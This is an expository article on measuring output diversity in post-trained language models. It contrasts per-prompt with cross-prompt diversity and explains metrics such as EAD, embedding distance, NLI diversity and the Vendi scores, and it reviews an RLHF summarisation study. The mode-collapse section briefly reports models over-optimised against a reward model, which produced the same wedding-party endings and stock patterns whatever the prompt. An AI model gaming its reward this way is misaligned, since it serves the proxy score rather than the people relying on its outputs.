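# Per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity in measuring how post-training narrows language model outputs

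## Two kinds of variety in a model's outputs

Output diversity is how much a large language model's responses differ from one another. The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant tends to reduce this diversity, by an amount that depends on which responses researchers compare. They can send the model the same prompt (the text a user gives it) many times and compare the responses, or send many different prompts and compare one response to each.

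*Per-prompt diversity* is the variety among repeated samples for one prompt, averaged over prompts. *Cross-prompt diversity* is the variety in a pool that holds one response to each of many prompts. Some papers call these per-input and across-input diversity. Training can sharply reduce one and barely change the other, so a study that measures only one can miss a narrowing or misdescribe it.

### From a prompt to a response

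A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines, for each prompt *x*, a probability distribution over all possible responses *y*, which papers usually write as π(y|x). The response a user reads is one draw from that distribution.

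Modest differences in probability at each token become very large differences over a sentence. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at each of twenty steps, about 82% of samples will contain the same twenty tokens. If its probability is 0.7 at each step, fewer than one sample in a thousand will contain that sequence.

Temperature is the usual control over this. At temperature τ, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches one. Temperature is a limited remedy for sameness, however. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural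 Language Generation*, concluded that such settings mostly change the form of the text and have little effect on its meaning.

### The methods of post-training

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Post-training* is everything developers do afterwards to turn that model into an assistant.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example responses, and training raises the probability of those responses, so the model imitates them.

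Good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to judge two responses than to compose one. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its training data are human comparisons: for each pair of responses to a prompt, someone has marked the better one, and the network learns to score that one higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. A penalty usually holds it near its starting point. In the version that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used, the quantity to maximise is

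R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL( π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x) )

where RM is the reward model's score, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another), and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

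A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model's weights. Rejection sampling selects responses the same way but trains the language model on them. Some papers, including Kirk et al., use the two names interchangeably.

With *AI feedback*, a language model supplies the preferences or scores instead of human judges. Any of the preference methods above can use this feedback.

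Developers commonly apply several post-training methods in sequence, so it is hard to tell which of them narrowed a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) addresses this problem by studying Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a checkpoint from every post-training stage.

### One request sixteen times, or sixteen requests once

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a joke sixteen times, each time in a fresh conversation, and fourteen of the answers are the same joke about a scarecrow. Per-prompt diversity on that prompt is low. The same person then makes sixteen unrelated requests, such as a soup recipe, a letter of resignation, and an explanation of the tides. The answers differ in subject because the requests do, but perhaps twelve of them begin by praising the request and then give a bulleted list. This is low cross-prompt diversity,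 and comparing the answers to the joke prompt alone would not reveal it.

One assistant might tell the same joke every time it is asked for one, yet write a recipe, a letter and an explanation in quite different styles. Another might tell sixteen different jokes but start each with the same line, which it also uses to start a soup recipe. A researcher who saw only the sixteen jokes could tell that they share an opening, but not whether the assistant uses that opening only for jokes or for everything it writes.

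Low variety is sometimes appropriate. Sixteen answers to a question about the capital of France should all agree. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) builds a framework on this point, which treats convergence as desirable when a question has a correct answer and as a failure when the user wants ideas.

### Generic replies and dull captions

Researchers noticed that neural text generators gave similar outputs to different prompts well before chat assistants existed. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, studied dialogue systems trained on film subtitles and Twitter conversations. A system trained on subtitles ranked "I don't know" first each time it was asked what it was doing, what its name was or how old it was. Four stock sentences made up 32% of the standard model's replies on the subtitle task. Only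 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle training data contained "I don't know", so the model had greatly amplified a common phrase.

To measure the problem, Li and colleagues introduced two scores, distinct-1 and distinct-2. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words generated, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the same total. Because the system gave one reply per message, the scores measured variety across replies to different messages, which is cross-prompt diversity. There was also some variety among the candidate replies to a single message. When the system was asked its name, for example, "My name is Robert" and "My name is John" were among the lower-ranked candidates. But the same few sentences kept ranking first for different messages.

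One version of the method therefore chose the reply T to a message S that maximised log p(T|S) − λ log p(T), rather than log p(T|S) alone. The subtracted term penalises replies that are probable whatever the message. On the subtitle task, this change raised distinct-2 from 0.0136 to 0.066. Li and colleagues wanted one non-trivial reply to each input, and they explicitly distinguished this aim from that of earlier work, which sought several different outputs for the same input.

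*Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) used "local diversity" for the ability to describe one image in many ways, and "global diversity" for the use of many different words and word combinations across a whole collection of captions. It examined global diversity in nine captioning systems. With one caption per image, the systems used between 598 and 2,611 different words, while human captions of the same images used 9,200 on average. A later survey of the field, *From Show to Tell* (2021), repeated the terms.

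Dialogue researchers, meanwhile, began to focus on diversity among responses to a single prompt. Tevet and Berant defined a diversity metric as a score for a set of responses to one context, and a system's diversity as the average of that score over contexts. They also complained that papers evaluated diversity in different ways. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, then explicitly distinguished two kinds of diversity. "Test Set Diversity" is measured by taking one response to each conversation in a test set and scoring them all together. "Multi-Response Diversity" is measured by taking several responses to each conversation, scoring each set separately and averaging the scores.

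Stasaski and Hearst note that the same metrics can measure both per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity. A distinct-2 score reported without further explanation therefore does not show which kind went up or down.

### The mode-collapse posts

Later discussions of assistants mostly ignored this distinction. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 forum post by a researcher writing as janus, collected odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a post-trained OpenAI model, and in some other models. The post took the term "mode collapse" from image generation, where it refers to a well-known failure of generative adversarial networks, and applied it to drastic biases towards particular completions and patterns.

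Several of its cases concern a single prompt. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer on every draw, that the question had no single answer, and many tokens had probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean to 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little on the bugs question, and at 1.9 the text soon broke down into nonsense.

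In other cases in the post, outputs are similar across different prompts. Answers to "Are AIs real?" followed almost the same template as answers to the question about bugs. A summarisation model that OpenAI had over-trained against its reward model summarised different Reddit posts in the same pattern, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". The best-known case is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that researchers there had accidentally over-trained against a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The evidence for this case is thin because the post reports it second-hand and the prompts all came from a collection of fiction.

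janus did notice a difference here. Dissimilar prompts sent text-davinci-002 towards different fixed endings, while the wedding party was "global". But the post used one name for everything.

The post also misidentified the cause of mode collapse in its main example, text-davinci-002. Its original title attributed the collapse to RLHF, but janus later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. In March 2023, a reply on the same forum disputed the link between RLHF and mode collapse in general. It compared several OpenAI models on a handful of prompts for random numbers. The model text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not strongly favor 97, and the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the other two models. The reply also doubted the link on theoretical grounds,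 because the KL penalty in RLHF should keep a model close to where it started, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

Commenters were unconvinced. One objected that token probabilities were the wrong place to look for wedding parties, because stories can vary freely from word to word and still all end at a wedding party. This is a good objection. The random-number test measures a single token after a fixed prompt, so even a clear result would not show whether unrelated prompts lead to similar text. The reply offered some evidence against one claim about per-prompt collapse but very little about cross-prompt collapse.

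Kirk and colleagues measured the two kinds of diversity separately on the same models. They linked "mode collapse", a pull towards one style of text even when the prompt changes, to a loss of cross-prompt diversity. They found that RLHF reduced cross-prompt diversity much less than per-prompt diversity.

### What recent studies mean by "diversity"

That separation has not become standard. An appendix to Dhingra's paper sorts six studies of post-training by what each compared. One is by Kirk and colleagues. The other five, all from 2025, are by Guo, Shang and Clavel; Shypula and colleagues; Lake and colleagues; Sorensen and colleagues; and Murthy and colleagues. The classifications and findings below are Dhingra's.

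| Study | Kind of variety | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Per-prompt and cross-prompt | Summarisation | RLHF improves generalisation to unfamiliar inputs and lowers diversity |
| Guo and colleagues | Cross-prompt | Five generation tasks, including summaries and stories | Instruction tuning tends to raise variety of wording and lower variety of syntax and meaning |
| Shypula and colleagues | Per-prompt | Open-ended code generation | Preference tuning lowers variety of wording and syntax but yields more semantic variety once quality counts, mainly through more valid outputs |
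| Lake and colleagues | Per-prompt, and within one response | Open-ended questions | Responses resemble one another more, and each covers more viewpoints |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Per-prompt | Tasks with many valid answers; open-ended chat | Post-trained models cover fewer of the valid answers and vary less |
| Murthy and colleagues | Within and between simulated personas | Association and similarity judgments | RLHF or reinforcement learning from AI feedback lowers diversity relative to instruction tuning |

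Three of the six studies measured variety for a single prompt and not across prompts, and only one measured both. One author picked the six, so they are weak evidence of how common each practice is in the literature as a whole. Guo and colleagues pooled responses to different prompts and found more varied wording after post-training, while Shypula and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt and found less. A reader who treats "diversity" as a single quantity will see these results as contradictory. The two studies also differ in their tasks and in the kind of post-training, so comparing them cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Finding that out requires taking both measurements on the same models, with the same metric and the same prompts.

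## How the two quantities are computed and related

Kirk and colleagues took both measurements from one set of samples. They gave each model N = 500 prompts from a test set and sampled K = 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 1. The result is a grid with 500 rows and 16 columns, in which each row holds the responses to one prompt. Let O_i be row i, let O_i[1] be the first response in that row, and let D be any metric that takes a set of responses and returns a number. Then:

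Per-prompt diversity = (1/N) · Σ_i D(O_i)

Cross-prompt diversity = D( {O_1[1], O_2[1], …, O_N[1]} )

The first formula scores each row separately and averages the 500 scores. The second scores the first column as a single set of 500 responses. Each row is a sample from π(y|x), the model's distribution of responses to one prompt, while the column is a sample from π(y), the distribution of responses when the prompt also varies. Cross-prompt diversity therefore depends on both the model and the prompts the researchers choose.

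The definitions don't specify which diversity metric to use for D. Kirk and colleagues used EAD, embedding distance and NLI diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used the same three and added the Vendi score. The choice matters because two metrics can move in opposite directions on the same samples. In that paper's story-writing task, a post-trained model's stories used more varied language than the base model's (per-prompt EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but were closer in meaning (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

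### Variety of wording

Li and colleagues used Distinct-1, the ratio of different words to all words in a text. It falls as a text gets longer, because any writer soon has to reuse common words. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out that psychologists had the same problem decades ago when they used the ratio to study children's speech, since the more a child said, the lower the score.

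Their corrected version, *expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD), changes the denominator. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, and someone fills C positions by drawing tokens uniformly at random. A given token is absent from one position with probability (V−1)/V, and from all C positions with probability ((V−1)/V)^C. The expected number of different tokens is therefore V · [1 − ((V−1)/V)^C]. EAD divides the actual number of different tokens, U, by this expected number:

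EAD = U / ( V · [1 − ((V−1)/V)^C] )

Kirk and colleagues applied the score to sequences of one to five tokens (n-grams) and averaged the results. Liu and colleagues tested the single-token version on ten dialogue systems whose responses crowdworkers had rated for diversity. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for the old score on one dataset, and 0.65 and 0.62 on the other. With only ten systems, these differences are only modest evidence that EAD tracks the ratings better.

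Liu and colleagues treated all tokens as equally likely, although no real text uses them equally often, because this gives an easily computed upper bound on the true expectation. They assumed that the true expectation would be roughly proportional to this bound. EAD stayed steady as texts grew longer on several corpora, but it fell on Twitter data. It approaches U/V for very long texts and can in theory exceed 1.

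The correction also has very little effect on small sets. Liu and colleagues suggest setting V to 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT, as a common standard. With this value, the expected number of different tokens in sixteen summaries of 40 tokens each (640 tokens) is about 633, so EAD is almost the same as the old ratio. For 500 such summaries (20,000 tokens), the expected number is about 14,700, so the correction is substantial.

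EAD does not account for meaning, so sixteen paraphrases of one idea can score high. It also does not account for position, so variety later in the responses can hide a shared opening. If 500 responses of 200 tokens each begin with the same ten tokens, the opening makes up only 5% of the text.

### Variety of meaning

To compute *embedding distance*, researchers pass each response through an encoder such as Sentence-BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. If e_1, …, e_n are the embeddings of n responses, each scaled to length 1, then the product e_i · e_j is the cosine of the angle between two of them, and

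Embedding distance = 1 − [1/(n(n−1))] · Σ_{i≠j} e_i · e_j

The distance is 0 when all the embeddings coincide and 1 when their average similarity is zero. It depends on the encoder, so any difference the encoder does not capture is lost. Across prompts, most of the distance may reflect subject matter. A soup recipe and a resignation letter will be far apart even if they follow the same layout.

*NLI diversity* uses a natural language inference model, a classifier that takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst defined it as a sum over all ordered pairs:

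NLI diversity = Σ_{i≠j} s(y_i, y_j), where s = 1 for contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for entailment

The order matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. "The soup is hot and salty" entails "The soup is hot", but not the reverse. The sum also grows with the size of the set. Sixteen responses give 240 ordered pairs and 500 give 249,500, so comparing the two kinds of diversity requires an average per pair. Papers also use different scales. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a score above 1.0 means contradictions outnumber entailments.

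Such classifiers are trained on short texts. Kirk and colleagues therefore passed them individual sentences sampled from the responses, so the score reflects little of a whole response's structure. A more basic limitation is that neutral pairs count as zero. Two stories with nothing in common neither entail nor contradict each other, so they add nothing to the score.

Stasaski and Hearst compared these metrics on two collections that Tevet and Berant had built, each with 200 conversations. In the first, a model wrote ten responses to each conversation, and a sampling setting such as temperature controlled their diversity. In the second, crowdworkers wrote five responses to each conversation and were told to vary the wording every time but to make the content either similar or different. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the intended level of diversity.

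| Score | Sampling setting varies | Content varies |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity, neutral pairs counted as 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| NLI diversity, weighted by the classifier's confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Counting n-grams works well when a sampling setting changes the wording, and poorly when people say the same thing in different words. On the second collection, the confidence intervals for embedding distance, human ratings, and the standard and confidence-weighted NLI scores overlap, so their order there means little. Every set in both collections consists of responses to a single conversation, so the results support these metrics as measures of per-prompt diversity. The metrics may not work equally well on a pool of responses to unrelated prompts.

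### The effective number of responses

Embedding distance is an average over pairs, so very different sets of responses can have the same distance. Suppose sixteen responses form two groups of eight, with identical responses inside each group and zero similarity between the groups. The average similarity is 7/15, so the distance is 0.53. If all sixteen responses instead differ and every pair has a similarity of 7/15, the distance is also 0.53, even though the first set contains only two distinct responses and the second contains sixteen.

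The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, separates these cases. It starts from a table of similarities between all n responses, with ones on the diagonal. After division by n, this matrix has eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n that are never negative and sum to 1, provided that the similarity function is of a suitable kind (cosine similarity is). The score is the exponential of their entropy:

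Vendi score = exp( Σ_i λ_i · ln(1/λ_i) )

If all n responses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two responses have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. So the score can be read as an effective number of different responses. In the example above, the two groups of eight score 2, and the sixteen evenly spread responses score about 7.7.

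Friedman and Dieng stress that the user decides what kind of diversity to measure by choosing the similarity function. With Sentence-BERT similarities, the Vendi score leaves out any differences between responses that the encoder doesn't capture. The score also cannot exceed the size of the set, so a row of 16 responses can score at most 16 and a pool of 500 at most 500.

The standard Vendi score also gives little weight to rare responses. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins of the Vendi Score*, generalized the score with an adjustable order q. For q other than 1, the score is (Σ_i λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q)). Consider 100 responses of which 90 are identical and the other ten are completely dissimilar to them and to one another. The effective number is 1.7 at order 1, which is the standard score, and 9.1 at order 0.1. At infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue counts, it is 1.1. Pasarkar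 and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A standard score of 1.7 alone therefore doesn't show whether the model ever produces unusual responses.

### An identity for entropy

Entropy gives the clearest relation between the two kinds of diversity. Take any feature F of a response, such as its opening words, its language or whether it contains a bulleted list. If the value f occurs with probability p(f), the entropy of F in bits is

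H(F) = Σ_f p(f) · log₂(1/p(f))

A feature that always takes the same value has an entropy of 0 bits. Four equally likely values give 2 bits, and sixteen give 4.

Let X be a prompt chosen at random from the test set. With entropy as the metric, per-prompt diversity is H(F|X), the entropy of F among responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Cross-prompt diversity is H(F), the entropy of F in the pool.

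The pool is a mixture of the distributions for each prompt, so p(f) = Σ_x p(x) · p(f|x). Substituting this for the p(f) outside the logarithm, and then subtracting H(F|X), gives

H(F) − H(F|X) = Σ_x p(x) · Σ_f p(f|x) · log₂( p(f|x) / p(f) )

The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that appears in the RLHF penalty. Here it shows how far the responses to one prompt depart from the pool. Its average over prompts is the *mutual information* I(F;X), and therefore

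H(F) = H(F|X) + I(F;X)

Mutual information measures how much the feature F depends on the prompt, as the number of bits by which knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about F. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so H(F) cannot be smaller than H(F|X). The two are equal only when every prompt gives the same distribution of F. For N equally likely prompts, mutual information is at most log₂ N bits, or about 9 bits for 500 prompts.

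The identity also applies to changes. If post-training removes 2 bits of per-prompt entropy and raises prompt dependence by 2 bits, the entropy of the pool does not change.

### Four assistants and four prompts

Four hypothetical assistants each receive the same four prompts: requests for a joke, a soup recipe, a resignation letter and an explanation of the tides. The feature F is the opening line. If an assistant has several opening lines for a prompt, it uses them equally often.

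Assistant A has four openings for each of the four prompts and never uses the same opening for two prompts. Pooled across prompts, its sixteen openings each have a probability of 1/16, so the pooled entropy is 4 bits. Assistant B has one fixed opening per prompt, different for each prompt. Assistant C chooses among the same four openings for every prompt, and assistant D always uses the same opening.

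| Assistant | Per-prompt entropy H(F\|X) | Pooled entropy H(F) | Prompt dependence I(F;X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: four own openings per prompt | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B: one own opening per prompt | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C: the same four openings everywhere | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D: the same opening everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Identifying the assistant takes two of the three numbers. A per-prompt entropy of 2 bits fits both A and C, and a per-prompt entropy of 0 fits both B and D. A pooled entropy of 2 bits fits both B and C, even though the prompt can be determined exactly from B's opening and not at all from C's. Prompt dependence is the same for A and B, and also for C and D.

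If post-training turns assistant C into assistant B, a study of repeated samples will find that all variety has gone, but a study of the pool will find no change. If post-training instead turns B into D, the pool's diversity falls from two bits to zero, but a study of repeated samples will find no change because B already had no per-prompt variety.

The result also depends on how finely the researcher defines the feature. Suppose B's four openings are "Great question about soup!", "Great question about tides!" and so on. They are all different as exact strings, so B has 2 bits of prompt dependence. If the researcher records only the pattern "Great question about X!", all four count as the same opening, and B becomes the same case as D.

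An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. For example, four prompts have an average per-prompt entropy of 1 bit if each has two equally likely openings, but also if two of them have four equally likely openings and the other two have only one.

### The same split for embeddings

Embedding distance obeys a similar identity, with variance in place of mutual information. Let m_x be the mean embedding of the responses to prompt x, and let m be the mean of the m_x over all prompts. For two independent responses to the same prompt, the expected similarity is m_x · m_x, or |m_x|². For responses to two independently chosen prompts, it is m · m, or |m|². This gives

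Per-prompt distance = 1 − average of |m_x|² over prompts

Cross-prompt distance = 1 − |m|²

The difference between them is the average of |m_x|² minus |m|². To see that this is a variance, expand |m_x − m|² into |m_x|² − 2 m_x · m + |m|² and average over prompts. The middle term becomes −2|m|², which leaves

Cross-prompt distance − per-prompt distance = average of |m_x − m|² over prompts

The right-hand side is the variance of the prompts' mean embeddings, so it is never negative and is zero only when all prompts have the same mean. In practice, the pool holds one response per prompt, so each pair comes from two different prompts. The exact result is therefore the variance with N − 1 instead of N in the denominator, which is 0.2% larger for 500 prompts.

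A worked example shows, as the entropy version does not, that cross-prompt distance can fall even when every mean vector m_x keeps its direction. Suppose a model has a per-prompt distance of 0.40 and a cross-prompt distance of 0.80, so that |m_x|² is 0.60 for every prompt and |m|² is 0.20. Post-training then clusters the responses to each prompt more tightly, raising |m_x|² to 0.90 without changing the direction of any m_x. Because every m_x grows by the same factor, |m|² rises in proportion, from 0.20 to 0.30. Per-prompt distance falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and cross-prompt distance falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

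The pool has become less diverse by this metric even though no prompt's typical response has moved closer to any other's. Responses to different prompts now measure as more similar because there is less random variation among the samples. If per-prompt distance has fallen sharply, a small fall in cross-prompt embedding distance is therefore also expected, and it is weak evidence of a shared template.

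### Where cross-prompt diversity can come out lower

With entropy or embedding distance, cross-prompt diversity cannot fall below per-prompt diversity on the same feature, except through sampling error. Kirk and colleagues found higher scores across prompts than within them for most metrics and models. But for their SFT model, the two EAD scores were about equal. They suggested that the model was close to the maximum EAD within single prompts, so its cross-prompt score had little room to be higher.

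The sizes of the sets may also have contributed, because per-prompt EAD is computed on 16 responses and cross-prompt EAD on 500. Consider an assistant that ignores the prompt and picks at random from sixteen sentences of ten tokens each, with no token repeated within or between sentences. Sixteen draws contain about ten different sentences on average, which gives an EAD of about 0.65. A pool of 500 draws contains all sixteen sentences, but that is only 160 different tokens out of 5,000, so EAD drops to about 0.03. The assistant therefore appears far less diverse across prompts than within them, although the prompt has no effect on its output.

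Entropy estimates can also err in the other direction. An assistant might draw its opening from millions of possibilities, again without regard to the prompt. Sixteen samples for one prompt will almost certainly have sixteen different openings, for an estimated entropy of 4 bits. The 500 openings in the pool will all differ too, for an estimated entropy of about 9 bits. The true gap is zero because the openings don't depend on the prompt, but the estimated gap of about 5 bits would suggest that they depend on it strongly.

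Researchers can avoid both errors by scoring pools of the same size as the rows. They would take one response to each of 16 prompts, score the set, repeat with other prompts and average the scores. In the EAD example, both scores would then be about 0.65. However, the size of the set also affects how easily a metric detects a template. Embedding distance doesn't require sets of the same size if the average excludes each response's similarity to itself. Including those similarities shrinks the distance by 6% for a set of 16 and by 0.2% for a set of 500.

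The rule can fail for two of the metrics even with unlimited samples. NLI diversity can be higher within a prompt than across prompts, because two answers to "are bugs real?" may contradict each other, while a soup recipe and a resignation letter do not.

The average per-prompt Vendi score can exceed the pooled score because researchers use the arithmetic mean. Suppose one prompt always yields the same response, and a second yields sixteen unrelated responses with equal probability, none of them resembling the first prompt's. The average Vendi score is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. In an evenly mixed pool, the first response has a probability of 1/2 and the others have 1/32 each, so the Vendi score is 8. The entropy identity applies to the logarithms of the scores, so the appropriate average is their geometric mean, which is 4. The pooled score is twice this mean, and the factor of 2 comes from the difference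 between the prompts.

### The conditional Vendi score

*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of split into a metric. The metric is meant to separate diversity caused by differences between prompts from diversity the model itself adds. Earlier methods did this by generating several outputs for each prompt. This one can work with one output per prompt because it treats similar prompts as approximate repetitions of one another.

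The method starts from n prompts with one response each. Let P be the matrix of similarities between the prompts and R the matrix of similarities between the responses. The two can come from different encoders. A third matrix, P∘R, multiplies them entry by entry, so that two items count as similar only if both their prompts and their responses are similar. With H now standing for the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, as in the ordinary Vendi score, the definitions are

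Conditional Vendi = exp( H(P∘R / n) − H(P / n) )

Information Vendi = exp( H(R / n) + H(P / n) − H(P∘R / n) )

When the two are multiplied, everything except H(R / n) cancels, so

Vendi = Conditional Vendi × Information Vendi

This relation comes from exponentiating both sides of the entropy identity. Conditional Vendi measures the part of the diversity due to the model, and Information Vendi measures the part due to the prompt.

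If all the prompts are identical, every entry of P is 1, H(P / n) is 0, and Conditional Vendi equals the ordinary Vendi score of the responses. If there are N unrelated prompts with K responses each, P∘R splits into N blocks, one for each prompt. The total entropy is ln N plus the average entropy of the blocks. Subtracting H(P / n), which is ln N, leaves that average, so Conditional Vendi equals the geometric mean of the per-prompt Vendi scores.

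If all the prompts are unrelated and each has only one response, P∘R has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so Conditional Vendi is 1 whatever the responses are. Without repeated samples, the method can't measure response diversity unless some of the prompts resemble one another.

The measured similarity between prompts depends on a bandwidth setting, σ. For most of their results, Jalali and colleagues used a Gaussian similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two embeddings. A large bandwidth makes all prompts look alike, so the score approaches the ordinary Vendi score of the pool, while a small one makes every distinct prompt unique. An appendix states that an overly large bandwidth reduces the score to the average per-prompt Vendi score, but this appears to be a mistake, because the formula gives that result for a small bandwidth with repeated samples. Jalali and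 colleagues chose the smallest bandwidth that kept the score stable between evaluations, which for text fell between 0.1 and 0.8.

Jalali and colleagues also proved that when prompts fall into well-separated groups, a version of the score that uses only the largest eigenvalues is close to a weighted geometric mean of the groups' Vendi scores. The approximation gets worse as the groups spread out or overlap. The score therefore measures diversity within groups of similar prompts, whereas per-prompt diversity holds the prompt fixed. If requests for a leek soup recipe and an onion soup recipe fall into one group, the difference between the two recipes counts towards the model's share of the diversity, even though it comes from the prompts.

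In one test, an image generator produced up to ten kinds of animal. One set of prompts named the animal and the other said only "an animal". The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of kinds in both sets. Conditional Vendi rose clearly when the prompts left the animal open, but only slightly when they named it. In a second test, on artificial data, the number of prompt clusters increased from one to four while the number of output clusters stayed fixed. Conditional Vendi fell from 2.21 to 1.34 and Information Vendi rose from 2.97 to 4.61, while their product changed little. This resembles the step from assistant C to assistant B, where the pool stays the same but the prompt accounts for more of its diversity.

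The evidence for language models is thinner. Jalali and colleagues used Llama 2 to generate 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures. The stories covered ten genres, with 20 subjects and themes in each. Conditional Vendi rose steadily, from 45.4 at a temperature of 0.4 to 49.6 at 1.3. A higher temperature should increase the model's own share, so a rise is expected, but this one is only 9% over a wide range of temperatures. Temperature may have little effect on the meaning of a story, as Tevet and Berant's results suggest, or much of the score may come from differences between similar prompts, which temperature does not change. Sampling repeatedly from each prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

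The method also needs a lot of data. On image data, the full score had not settled by 25,000 samples. The version that keeps only the 10,000 largest eigenvalues settled before 15,000, as did a variant of order 2, called Conditional RKE:

Conditional RKE = Σ_ij P_ij² / Σ_ij (P_ij · R_ij)²

This is one divided by a weighted average of the squared similarity between responses, in which pairs with similar prompts count for more. It requires no eigenvalues, so it takes much less computation. However, the grid that Kirk and colleagues used has only 8,000 responses per model. A study of that size already has repeated samples for every prompt, so it can measure per-prompt diversity directly. The conditional score is more useful for large collections of prompts and responses in which each prompt occurs only once.

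## What the RLHF generalisation and diversity study found

Kirk and colleagues studied how each stage of RLHF affects how well a model handles prompts unlike its training data and how varied its outputs are.

### Models, data and training

The main experiments started from LLaMA 7B, a 2023 base model with 7 billion parameters. A second set used OPT, an older and generally weaker family, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. These models are old and small by current standards, and their post-training was much simpler than a current assistant's.

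The task was to summarise Reddit posts. The training data held about 120,000 posts with summaries, and about 64,000 comparisons in which paid annotators had picked the better of two summaries according to a list of criteria. From these data Kirk and colleagues built three systems:

- The SFT model learned to imitate the summaries in the dataset.
- The RLHF model started as a copy of the SFT model and then trained against a reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The KL penalty had a weight β of 0.05.
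- Best-of-16 drew sixteen summaries from the SFT model at a temperature of 0.7 and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest.

Best-of-16 serves as a control because it uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. A loss of diversity that appears under RLHF but not under best-of-16 should therefore come from the reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues froze the first 80% of each model's layers during training to save computation.

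The study used GPT-4 only to judge quality, by comparing each model's summary with a reference summary. On the Reddit comparisons, GPT-4's choices matched the annotators' 71.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. In GPT-4's evaluations, best-of-16 scored higher than RLHF, and RLHF scored higher than SFT, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the fine-tuning data. All the preference labels used in training came from people, so the study did not directly test AI feedback.

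### LLaMA: a large drop and a small one

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity on the grid described earlier, sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. The RLHF model scored far below the SFT model on per-prompt EAD and embedding distance. Its cross-prompt diversity was also generally lower, but by much less.

The paper charts the LLaMA results without printing their values, but the axes give a rough idea of scale. In the scatter plots of the systems, the axis marks run from 0.4 to 0.8 for per-prompt EAD, but only from 0.85 to 0.87 for cross-prompt EAD. For embedding distance, the marks are at 0.3 and 0.4 within prompts and run from 0.75 to 0.77 across prompts.

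Best-of-16 outputs were at least as diverse across prompts as the SFT model's on both metrics. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone cannot explain the RLHF model's drop in cross-prompt diversity. GPT-4 also rated best-of-16's summaries the highest, so in this experiment higher quality did not require less diversity across prompts, though it did take sixteen times as many samples. The per-prompt charts leave out best-of-16, so they don't show whether picking the top summary makes repeated answers to one post more alike.

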